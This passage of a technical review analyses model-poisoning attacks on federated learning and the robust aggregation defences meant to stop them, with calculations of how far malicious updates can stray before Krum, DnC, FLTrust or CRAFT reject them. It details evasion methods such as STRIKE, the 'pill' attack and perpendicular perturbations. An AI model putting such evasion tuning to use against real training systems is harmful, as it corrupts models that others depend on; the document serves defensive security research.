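Unequal noise across clients can change the result much more. Min-Max bases its limit on the distance between the two gradients that are farthest apart, and an attacker who controls only a few clients may not control the noisy ones.

Suppose 45 of 50 clients have gradients with an expected squared distance of *v* from the mean, and the other five are noisier, with 9*v*. An attacker who sees all 50 gradients finds that the largest distance between any two is about √(18*v*), and pushes its update by about 3√*v*. An attacker with ten random clients has a 31% chance of having none of the noisy ones. In that case, it finds a largest distance of about √(2*v*), a third of the true one, and pushes its update by only about 1.05√*v*.

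Krum rejects the bolder update. Each of its 29 nearest benign neighbours is at a squared distance of about 10*v*, so the update scores roughly 300*v*, whereas a typical quiet client scores about 108*v*. The cautious update scores 64*v* against 77*v* for a quiet client, so Krum selects it. Here the attacker who knows less succeeds, because Min-Max uses the noisiest clients as its standard for what is normal, while Krum favours the quietest. An attacker who knew that the server used Krum would choose a more cautious update.

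Experiments don't clearly show this advantage. On FEMNIST, where clients differ a great deal, Shejwalkar and Houmansadr found that Min-Max had an impact on Krum of 0.1 points with full knowledge and 1.1 with partial knowledge, a difference that could easily be noise. They say that on such data the malicious gradients can be very far from the benign ones, and that Krum easily discards them.

### What heterogeneous data changes

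Heterogeneous data makes *V* larger. If the compromised clients are a random sample, this increases the attacker's error and the distances between benign updates in the same proportion, so an attacker with ten clients still overshoots by about 5%. But the malicious update can move further from the true gradient without standing out more.

That may be why Shejwalkar and Houmansadr found that attacks did more damage as heterogeneity increased, even when the attacker saw no benign gradients. They divided MNIST and Purchase unevenly among clients, using Fang and colleagues' method, and compromised 20% of the clients. Every attack's impact rose with heterogeneity under both Multi-Krum and the median, which they attribute to the rules being less able to identify malicious gradients. The experiment had no full-knowledge attacker for comparison, so having to estimate the benign gradients could also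 have weakened the attacks more as heterogeneity increased.

The compromised clients may also all come from one group with similar data. Let *W* be the part of *V* due to noise within a client and *B* the part due to differences between groups, and suppose the groups differ in unrelated directions. The attacker's centre is then off by an additional squared distance of *B*. But the attacker also fails to see *B* in the distances between its own gradients, so it pushes less. The squared distance to benign clients from other groups comes to

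$$2V + \frac{2W}{m}$$

The two errors almost cancel. With ten clients and *W* equal to half of *V*, the malicious update is only 2.5% too far out, but γ falls from 1.05√*V* to 0.74√*V*. A biased sample therefore reduces the attack's damage more than its stealth, at least against a filter based on distances between whole updates.

An attack that depends on finding the exact limit can lose most of its impact when the attacker has to estimate the benign gradients. On FEMNIST with Krum, the attack tailored to Krum lost nine-tenths of its impact. Min-Sum, which does not use the aggregation rule, had a smaller impact to begin with, but it fell only from 9.8 points to 8.0. Estimating made less difference against Multi-Krum, where Min-Max had an impact of 79.5 points with or without the benign gradients.

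A poor estimate also matters less when the attacker controls more clients. *An Analysis of Untargeted Poisoning Attack and Defense Methods* (2023) tested Fang and colleagues' attack in federated systems that learn to rank search results. Under Krum, the attack was more effective with full knowledge than without it when 10% or 20% of clients were malicious, but the gap narrowed at 30% and 40%. The paper attributes this to an attacker with that many clients having enough information to poison the model without being filtered out.

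The additional malicious updates could explain the result just as well. In the equal-noise calculation with 100 clients, Krum can still select a malicious update up to 1.11√*V* from the true gradient when 10 clients are compromised. With 40 compromised clients, the limit rises to 2.26√*V* because copies of the malicious update make up most of the nearest neighbours Krum uses to score it. Even an update based on a poor estimate would then fall within the limit.

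### A filter that exposes poor estimates

A poor estimate has its largest measured effect on a defence that Shejwalkar and Houmansadr call divide-and-conquer (DnC). The server draws a random subset of the parameters, subtracts the average update and finds the direction in which the updates vary most. It scores each update by its squared distance from the average along that direction, discards the updates with the highest scores and averages the rest. The table shows attack impacts on FEMNIST, where accuracy without an attack is 86.6%.

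| Attack | Full knowledge | Partial knowledge |
|---|---|---|
| Best attack tailored to another rule | 48.1 | 12.7 |
| Min-Max | 13.8 | 9.3 |
| Min-Sum | 79.3 | 11.7 |
| Attack tailored to DnC | 78.6 | 10.2 |

Min-Sum retains only 15% of its impact, and the attack tailored to DnC retains 13%. But Min-Sum retains most of its impact under Krum, so the filter matters as much as the estimate.

The guarantee behind DnC suggests a reason. If a fraction ε of the updates are malicious and the variance in any direction is at most σ², the two groups are separable when the squared distance between their means is at least

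$$\frac{6\sigma^2}{\varepsilon}$$

With a fifth of clients malicious, this is 30σ². If benign noise is spread evenly over *k* directions, σ² is *V*/*k*, and a malicious update at distance √*V* is separable once *k* reaches 30. For large models with interchangeable clients, *k* is probably well above 30. When clients' data differ, their updates may vary strongly along a few directions, which raises σ² and makes malicious updates along those directions harder to detect. But the attacker has to identify those directions, and a handful of its own gradients may not be enough.

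This advantage for the server disappears if it first uses resampling, a technique meant to make heterogeneous updates more alike. With resampling, Min-Max had an impact of 80.5 points with full knowledge and 79.1 with partial knowledge. DnC then receives averages of randomly drawn updates, which probably mixes malicious updates with benign ones before DnC can separate them.

### Hiding among skewed honest updates

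Liu and colleagues designed the STRIKE attack to exploit the skewed gradients that heterogeneous data produce. Robust aggregation rules tend to accept the densest group of updates as honest. If that group comes from honest clients but sits to one side of the overall average, the rules tend to accept malicious updates placed inside it and reject honest updates outside it.

The attacker knows every honest gradient but not the aggregation rule. It first computes the vector from the mean of the honest gradients to their median, since the median usually lies on the same side of the mean as the densest group. It then selects the *n* − 2*m* honest gradients that extend furthest in that direction. With the *m* malicious ones, they make up the *n* − *m* updates that the server expects to be honest. The malicious updates start at the selected group's average and move away from the overall average,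 in proportion to each parameter's standard deviation, for as long as their distance from the group stays within the largest distance between any two gradients in it. The paper is inconsistent about this last step, because the optimisation it solves uses the sign of the group's average rather than the sign of the difference between that average and the overall average.

On FEMNIST with 20% of clients malicious, STRIKE reduced accuracy under DnC to 17.6%, while the best of six earlier attacks reduced it only to 75.4%. The gap was much smaller on CIFAR-10 (59.2% against 60.8%), where Liu and colleagues suggest that the gradients are less skewed. In a test with 50 clients, they also found that STRIKE reduced accuracy more than the other attacks did at every share of malicious clients from 10% to 40%.

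Part of STRIKE's lead on FEMNIST may come from the attacker's knowledge rather than from the use of skewness. Liu and colleagues classify Min-Max and Min-Sum as partial-knowledge attacks, and under DnC these left accuracies of 75% and 77%, respectively. In Shejwalkar and Houmansadr's tests, Min-Max left an accuracy of 77% with partial knowledge and 73% with full knowledge, while Min-Sum left 75% with partial knowledge and only 7% with full knowledge. A full-knowledge Min-Sum attack might therefore have matched STRIKE, although the two experiments differ in other ways.

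An attacker with partial knowledge would have trouble locating the dense group. Even if a parameter's values are Gaussian, and so not skewed, the median and mean of ten clients typically differ by about 0.2 standard deviations because of sampling error. Real skewness has to produce a larger gap than that in a typical parameter before the search direction is informative.

### Altering only some parameters

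*Poisoning with A Pill* (Guo, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes a method that tolerates a poor estimate better. The attacker sees only its own compromised clients. It averages their honest updates and uses the result as most of the malicious update. It then applies an existing attack such as Min-Max to a small part of the network, which the paper calls a pill. The pill contains one neuron or channel per layer, except in the last two layers. To choose it, the attacker starts from a random neuron and follows the largest weights from layer to layer. The attacker then rescales the pill and the rest of the update to bring the direction and distance closer to those of benign updates.

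With equal noise, averaging ten clients' gradients gives the update an honest part that is closer to an unseen benign gradient than another benign gradient would be, by 0.9*V* in squared distance. The pill can add that much squared distance before the whole update looks unusually distant. If the pill has 0.1% of the parameters, each can be 30 standard deviations from its mean. With two clients instead of ten, the difference is still 0.5*V*, so the quality of the estimate matters less than it does for an attack that moves every parameter.

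With 50 clients, ten of them malicious, and identically distributed Fashion-MNIST data, the pill raised the error that Min-Max caused under Multi-Krum from 43% to 67%. For sign flipping, a crude attack that reverses an honest update, it raised the error from 11% to 76%. Guo and colleagues also tracked the distance scores that Multi-Krum uses. With the pill, the malicious clients' average scores closely matched those of benign clients throughout training, and some looked more benign than the genuine ones.

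The pill was much less effective against DnC. On identically distributed CIFAR-10 data, the error without an attack was 44%, and the four attacks with a pill raised it to 51–54%. Under Multi-Krum, the same attacks raised it from 50% to about 90%.

A server could also flag an update for being too close to the others. Bhagoji and colleagues propose a test that compares an update's smallest and largest distances from the other updates with the range among benign clients. It flags the update if the distances differ too much from that range in either direction. Their basic targeted attack came from a single client that saw no other updates. The distances between that client's updates and the benign ones kept shrinking during training, while the distances among benign updates stayed roughly constant, so the test could detect the attack.

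### How often does the server accept the malicious update?

The published results are mostly measurements of model accuracy, which don't show whether a filter worked. A malicious update might do little damage because the server rejected it, or because the server accepted it and it was harmless.

Shejwalkar and Houmansadr plotted the share of malicious updates that DnC kept in each round against how far those updates had moved from the benign mean. On MNIST, DnC failed to filter out the Min-Sum attack or the attack by Fang and colleagues, but their updates had moved so little that accuracy stayed high. On CIFAR-10 with AlexNet, DnC removed the malicious updates of every attack except the one designed against it, whose updates got through only by staying close to the benign mean. All of these attackers saw the benign gradients.

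A limited search found no study that reports how often a defence accepts the same attack with full and with partial knowledge. The distance scores for the pill come from an attacker with partial knowledge, and there are no full-knowledge scores to compare them with. Huang and colleagues report how often their attack with synthetic images got past each defence, but they do not make this comparison either. Nobody seems to have checked the predicted 5% overshoot for ten clients against a filter's decisions.

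### Would anyone notice the lower accuracy?

Even if an update passes the filter, the server can still detect the attack if the model gets noticeably worse. Bhagoji and colleagues test for this separately. The server applies one client's update to the global model and compares the result's accuracy on validation data with that of a model built from all the other updates. Their basic attack failed both this test and the distance test. The stealthier version avoided detection in almost every round, which was possible because the attacker wanted one image misclassified and had no reason to lower accuracy on the rest.

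An untargeted attacker cannot hide its result in this way, because low accuracy is its aim. A better estimate of the benign updates may help its updates pass the filter, but the resulting damage is easier to see. Keeping the best earlier model does not fully protect the server, because Shejwalkar and Houmansadr measure impact on the most accurate global model from all of training, and their attacks still did great damage.

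For the same reason, an attacker with a poor estimate may go unnoticed for longer. On FEMNIST with DnC, the strongest full-knowledge attack reduced accuracy from 87% to 7%, which any operator with test data would notice. The strongest partial-knowledge attack reduced it to 74%, and an operator who has never trained the model on honest updates alone has no way of knowing that it would otherwise have been 87%.

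## Can the server make the estimate worse or less useful?

The server can do little to make the estimate less accurate, because the attacker computes it from its own clients' data and the broadcast global models, and training needs both. Most defences therefore narrow the range of malicious updates that can go undetected, or check updates against something the attacker can't see, such as a dataset that only the server holds.

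### Averaging each client's gradients over time

"A Little Is Enough" hides a shift inside the noise that makes benign gradients differ, so the server can weaken it by having clients upload less noisy vectors. With client momentum, each client *i* sends a running average of its gradients:

$$m_{i,t} = (1-\beta)\, g_{i,t} + \beta\, m_{i,t-1}$$

*Byzantine Machine Learning Made Easy by Resilient Averaging of Momentums* (2022) credits El Mhamdi, Guerraoui and Rouault with the first paper on this defence. They found in 2021 that it helped some robust rules against the "A Little Is Enough" and inner-product manipulation attacks. Karimireddy, He and Jaggi reached the same idea independently in *Learning from History for Byzantine Robust Optimization* (2020) and added convergence proofs.

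If the noise is independent from round to round, the variance of the running average settles at

$$(1-\beta)^2\left(1 + \beta^2 + \beta^4 + \dots\right)V = \frac{1-\beta}{1+\beta}\,V$$

For β = 0.9 this is *V*/19, so the standard deviation falls by a factor of about 4.4. The true gradient changes slowly, so it keeps most of its length. Without momentum, if ten of 51 clients shift each parameter by one standard deviation, the median moves by about 0.3σ. If ρ, the squared length of the true gradient divided by *V*, is 0.1, a typical parameter's true gradient is 0.32σ, so the shift can cancel nearly all of it. With momentum, the same attack moves the median by 0.07 of the original σ, about a fifth of the true gradient. An attacker who kept the old shift would be 4.4 of the new standard deviations from the mean and easy to filter.

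Karimireddy and colleagues also prove that the server needs some memory of earlier rounds. For any rule that ignores which client sent what in those rounds, there is a strongly convex problem on which the error never falls below a level proportional to the compromised share times the noise variance. With momentum and a suitable robust rule, the error keeps shrinking. Up to constant factors, the number of rounds needed to reach a given accuracy is proportional to 1/*n* plus the compromised share, where *n* is the number of clients. With 50 clients, 10% of them compromised, training therefore takes about six times as many rounds as it would without an attack.

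The constants are poor, however. The proof for centered clipping, which limits each upload's distance from the previous aggregate, allows an error of up to 4,000 times the product of the compromised share of clients and the squared distance between benign updates. *Byzantine Machine Learning Made Easy* criticizes the result for covering only attackers who control less than 1/9.7 of the clients.

The experiments are more encouraging. Karimireddy and colleagues trained an image classifier on CIFAR-10 with 25 clients, of which five were compromised, or 11 when the attack was inner-product manipulation. Momentum generally improved every robust rule they tried. With centered clipping, accuracy under both attacks was very close to accuracy without an attack. The attackers could see all the benign gradients, but the clients' data were identically distributed. *Byzantine Machine Learning Made Easy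 by Resilient Averaging of Momentums* reports tests with a wider range of attacks and robust rules than El Mhamdi and colleagues used.

Momentum works by leaving the attacker little room to manipulate the result, but it doesn't make the attacker's estimate worse. The attacker can also average its own honest gradients over time, which raises ρ from 0.1 to 1.9 if the true gradient barely changes over about ten rounds. The cosine between its ten-client average and the true gradient then rises from 0.71 to 0.97. Past global models also become more useful, because nine-tenths of each benign client's next upload is already fixed. If the server takes a plain average, an attacker with 10 of 50 clients can recover the other clients' average momentum from the last round and only has to guess the new tenth. This reduces its error from 0.35 to 0.15 of the momentum's standard deviation.

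The adaptive attack in *Byzantines can also Learn from History* uses this information. It starts from a reference between the last aggregate momentum and the current average, then adds a perturbation perpendicular to that reference, so that it doesn't directly oppose the direction around which the server clips. The paper reports that the attack lowered accuracy by up to 33% under centered clipping and other robust rules. Its attackers know the benign clients' data, so this result is an upper bound for an attacker who has to estimate. Estimating may weaken the attack only slightly, though, because every client has the last aggregate.

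Momentum is less useful when clients hold different data, because averaging over time removes minibatch noise but not lasting differences between clients. If those differences make up 20% of *V*, β = 0.9 reduces the total spread by a factor of 2.0 instead of 4.4. If they make up 80%, the factor is only 1.1. A phone that takes part only once has no past gradients to average.

*Byzantine-Robust Muon* (2026) applies a robust rule to clients' momenta in Muon, an optimiser that orthogonalises the momentum of each weight matrix. The length of each step is limited whatever the clients send, so an attacker can change a step's direction but can't lengthen it beyond that limit. The paper's bounds imply that, for a sufficiently small learning rate, the loss falls as long as the aggregate's error is less than half the size of the true gradient.

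### Looking for a direction that malicious updates share

Divide-and-conquer (DnC), the filter that exposed poor estimates on FEMNIST, also leaves the attacker's estimate unchanged. It relies on colluding clients all pushing in the same direction. Each malicious update may be no further from the benign mean than a benign update is, but together the malicious updates create unusual variance along that direction.

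The server looks for that direction in a random sample of parameters (10,000 in the experiments by Shejwalkar and Houmansadr) and discards the updates furthest from the average along it. The number it discards is proportional to *m*. It can repeat this with new samples and average only the updates it never discards.

Sampling makes the calculation practical for large models, and the attacker can't know which parameters the server will draw. But a sample can miss an attack. If the attacker changes only 100 of a million parameters, a sample of 10,000 contains none of them 37% of the time. Five independent samples would all miss them less than 1% of the time, but the published experiments use only one.

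To test DnC, the researchers designed an adaptive attack in which the attacker knows the filter and all the benign gradients, but not the random sample. The attack searches for the perturbation scale at which DnC keeps the most malicious updates. The table gives the highest impact of any attack tested, in percentage points, when a fifth of clients are compromised and data is identically distributed. For the earlier rules, each attack is measured against the rule that left the highest accuracy.

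| Setting | Best earlier rule | DnC |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, AlexNet | 36.8 | 6.1 |
| CIFAR-10, VGG11 | 32.5 | 6.3 |
| AlexNet, 10 of 50 clients per round | 14.0 | 3.4 |
| VGG11, 10 of 50 clients per round | 8.7 | 4.1 |
| Purchase | 3.4 | 1.8 |
| MNIST | 2.5 | 1.9 |

These attackers see every benign gradient, so an attacker who has to estimate them should do no better. On heterogeneous FEMNIST data, DnC protects the model only against attackers who can't see the benign gradients. The strongest of those reduces accuracy to 73.9%. Shejwalkar and Houmansadr compare this with 66.4% for Krum, but that figure leaves out the Min-Sum attack. With Min-Sum included, Krum's accuracy falls to 61.3%, about the same as the trimmed mean's, so DnC's advantage against an attacker with partial knowledge is larger than they claim.

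The server also has to set how many clients DnC removes. If it underestimates the number of compromised clients, malicious updates remain, and if it overestimates the number, it discards benign ones.

### Comparing updates with trusted data

A server with its own clean data can compute a reference gradient that no client sees. FLTrust compares the direction of each update with such a reference. *Byzantines can also Learn from History* points out that in many applications the server can't get this data, since privacy is often the reason for using federated learning.

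The attacker can estimate the server's reference gradient without seeing it, because the reference and the attacker's average both approximate the true gradient. Suppose ρ = 0.1, the data are identically distributed, and the reference is as accurate as an average over ten clients. The reference then has a cosine of about 0.21 with one benign gradient and 0.50 with the average of ten compromised clients' gradients. The attacker's average therefore looks more trustworthy than any benign client's update, and the attacker can add a perpendicular perturbation twice as long as the average before the cosine falls to the benign level.

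FLTrust therefore makes it hard for an attacker to reverse the gradient, but the attacker can still push the model in a direction nearly perpendicular to it. PoisonedFL's random direction is nearly perpendicular to the gradient, which may be why the attack did so much damage under FLTrust in one of its two MNIST tests.

Another defence, Balance, uses distance instead. The server accepts an update if its distance from the reference is below a multiple of the reference's length, and lowers that multiple during training, as described in *Advancing Hybrid Defense for Byzantine Attacks in Federated Learning* (Yue, Jin and colleagues, 2024). In the example above, a benign gradient's distance from the reference is 2.35 times the reference's length, while the exact reverse of the attacker's average is only 1.73 times that length away, so any limit that accepts typical benign gradients would also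 accept the reversed average. With ρ = 1, the figures are 1.0 and 1.95, so a limit between them accepts the benign gradient and rejects the reversed average. Because client momentum raises ρ, it should complement trusted data.

Some servers may have no data but know a few trustworthy clients. *EnCAgg* (Zhang, Yang and colleagues, 2026) assumes the server knows at least two benign clients. The server projects all updates onto the two directions in which they vary most and sets the clustering radius from the distance between the known benign updates. It then generates artificial points near the edge of the benign cluster and clusters again. These points can connect the cluster to honest updates that the first clustering left out.

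Their attackers resemble the one with partial knowledge. They can compute honest gradients from their own data and share them, but they don't know the aggregation rule. Each decides independently in every round whether to attack. Zhang and colleagues report better results than earlier defences, whether the share of malicious clients is low or high. This threat model excludes an attacker who knows how the clustering works, and the method would be much weaker if the attacker took over one of the trusted clients.

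### Random groups and random clients

A server can also average randomly drawn updates before filtering them, as resampling does. The attacker can't predict which updates the server will combine with its own, but it doesn't need to, because averaging increases the share of the filter's inputs that include a malicious update. If a fifth of updates are malicious, 36% of averages of two updates and 49% of averages of three contain at least one malicious update.

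In Shejwalkar and Houmansadr's tests on FEMNIST, resampling usually helped attackers who didn't see the benign updates. It raised the impact of Min-Max from 1.1 to 63.6 points under Krum and from 24.7 to 80.6 under the trimmed mean. Under Bulyan, it reduced the impact of Min-Max from 18.7 to 10.0 points and that of Min-Sum from 30.4 to 8.1, but it raised the impact of the attack designed for Bulyan from 40.5 to 49.6.

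Selecting fewer clients per round works better. When the server used 10 of 50 clients instead of all 50, the average impact of the partial-knowledge attack fell by 17.8 points on AlexNet and 19.7 on VGG11. The impact of the full-knowledge attack, which needs no estimate, also fell, by 14.4 and 22.8 points, so most of the decrease is unrelated to the estimate.

### Keeping the rule secret

If the server keeps its aggregation rule secret, the attacker has to use a generic attack. The same experiments with 10 of 50 clients show how much this reduces the attack's impact. The table compares the impact of the attack tailored to each rule with that of the strongest of three generic attacks: "A Little Is Enough", Min-Max and Min-Sum. None of the attackers sees the benign updates.

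| Server's rule | AlexNet, rule known | AlexNet, rule secret | VGG11, rule known | VGG11, rule secret |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Krum | 15.8 | 14.9 | 12.7 | 11.8 |
| Multi-Krum | 14.4 | 15.5 | 9.4 | 8.8 |
| Bulyan | 27.9 | 22.3 | 17.6 | 16.6 |
| Trimmed mean | 9.8 | 6.5 | 8.1 | 5.2 |
| Median | 16.4 | 15.8 | 10.7 | 9.9 |
| Adaptive federated averaging | 36.7 | 3.6 | 14.7 | 2.1 |
| Validation-based defence | 54.3 | 5.7 | 58.1 | 7.1 |

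Keeping the rule secret gains little for the five standard rules, because generic attacks already exploit what they have in common. It matters a great deal for the last two, which have specific weaknesses. For example, the validation-based defence fails when every malicious update is enormous, but an attacker who tried that without knowing the rule would fail if the server used Krum. The table slightly favours the attacker, because a real attacker wouldn't know in advance which generic attack works best. But a rule kept secret for a long time may leak.

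The server could also switch between rules. Yue and colleagues propose a hybrid defence that chooses among several existing ones, for a server that doesn't know which attacks to expect or how many clients are malicious. They report better average performance and fewer severe failures than with a single rule. They then designed an attack, Trapsetter, which steers training towards a model that is close to the original but performs badly. It increased attack impact by 5–15% over earlier attacks. Their attackers have full access to all clients' data, so the result doesn't show whether Trapsetter works when attackers have to estimate other clients' updates.

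### Compression footprints

Clients often compress their updates to save bandwidth, which loses a little detail. *Compression Footprints as Security Signals for Model-Poisoning Defense in Federated Learning* (September 2026) presents CRAFT, a method that tests updates by the detail they lose, since honest and malicious updates can lose different kinds.

The server decompresses the updates and rescales each parameter using its median and typical deviation across clients. It then compresses and decompresses every update again and records five numbers, which together form the footprint. These are the relative size of the error, its mean square, the change in direction, the change in the share of near-zero entries and the compression ratio.

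The server next finds the client whose footprint has a majority of all clients within the smallest radius. It gives every client a weight according to its distance *d* from that centre, measured in multiples of the radius:

$$a = \frac{1}{1 + (2d)^4}$$

A client halfway to the edge gets a weight of 0.5, one at the edge 0.06, and one at twice the radius 0.004. The server then takes a weighted median of the updates.

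In tests with identically distributed data and 9 malicious clients out of 25, CRAFT had the highest accuracy in 7 of 18 combinations of dataset and attack, and was within 1.7 points of the best method in the rest. CRAFT and DnC each beat the other in nine combinations. CRAFT may still be easier to deploy because it doesn't require knowing how many clients are malicious. The results don't distinguish between attackers who see benign updates and those who estimate them.

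The footprint is less secret than a server's dataset because an attacker can run the compressor on its own honest updates. The five numbers that summarise the whole update should also be much easier to estimate than millions of parameters. The rescaling is harder to reproduce because the server's medians and deviations depend on every client's update.

The paper tests one limited adaptive attack. The attacker ran candidate updates through all of CRAFT and picked the scale of inner-product manipulation that moved the result furthest. This made little difference on CIFAR-10 and Purchase. On Fashion-MNIST, it lowered accuracy more, and the malicious clients' combined weight occasionally jumped, though it stayed below their 36% share of clients. The attacker changed only the length of its update, so it never tried to imitate an honest client's footprint.

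CRAFT is designed for clients with similar data. As clients' data became more uneven in experiments on CIFAR-10, the weight of Min-Max attackers rose from 0.28% to 1.21%, which is still very low. CRAFT also takes more server time, about 1.35 seconds per round on CIFAR-10, compared with 0.40 seconds for averaging compressed updates.

### Privacy noise blurs the filter more than the estimate

Clients that add random noise to their updates for privacy might seem to make the attacker's job harder. But the attacker can compute its own gradients without noise. If the noise adds an expected squared length of *N* to each benign update, the attacker's expected squared error in estimating the other clients' average is

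$$V\left(\frac{1}{m} + \frac{1}{n-m}\right) + \frac{N}{n-m}$$

The benign updates now have a variance of *V* + *N*, and a distance filter has to allow for all of that variance. With 100 clients, 20 of them compromised, and *N* = 3*V*, the attacker's error rises by about a quarter, from 0.25√*V* to 0.32√*V*. The distance at which Krum still selects a malicious update doubles, from 1.28√*V* to 2.56√*V*. This fits Wang and colleagues' finding that strong privacy noise let small shares of compromised clients do great damage even under robust aggregation rules.

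Client momentum can recover some of this loss. If clients add fresh noise to every gradient and then average them over rounds with β = 0.9, the standard deviation of the privacy noise also falls by a factor of 4.4. The averages reveal no more than the noisy gradients would.

### Can the server filter updates it cannot see?

Raj P V and colleagues note that a server can inspect participants' updates only when secure aggregation is not used. Secure aggregation therefore prevents the server from using Krum, DnC, FLTrust or CRAFT in their usual forms, but it does not hinder an attacker who estimates other clients' updates from its own gradients.

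Centered clipping is safe to combine with secure aggregation only if each client proves that its hidden update is within the clipping limit. Karimireddy and colleagues describe the two as compatible, and *Secure Aggregation Is Not All You Need* (2022) repeats this. The rule is a sum with one term per client, so clients could clip their own updates and then mask them. But the server would see only the total, so without proofs it could not tell whether a malicious client had skipped the clipping.

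*ByzSecAgg* instead combines secure aggregation with Multi-Krum, which needs the distance between every pair of updates. Ordinary secure aggregation needs only one sum, but with 100 clients this protocol has to obtain 4,950 distances without exposing the updates. The number of distances grows with the square of the number of clients.

A less demanding compromise is to sum updates securely in small groups and filter the group totals. This has the same problem as resampling. If 20 of 100 clients were compromised and clients were randomly placed in groups of five, only 32% of groups would be free of malicious updates, so a filter that relies on the majority would fail. If five were compromised, 77% of groups would be clean. Smaller groups would help the filter but give each client less privacy.

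An encrypted channel between the server and each client is enough if the aim is only to hide benign updates from the attacker. Unlike secure aggregation, it still lets the server filter the updates. On FEMNIST, the attacker did the least damage when the server used DnC and the attacker couldn't see the benign updates, which is the situation this setup would create. However, clients have to trust the server with their individual updates.
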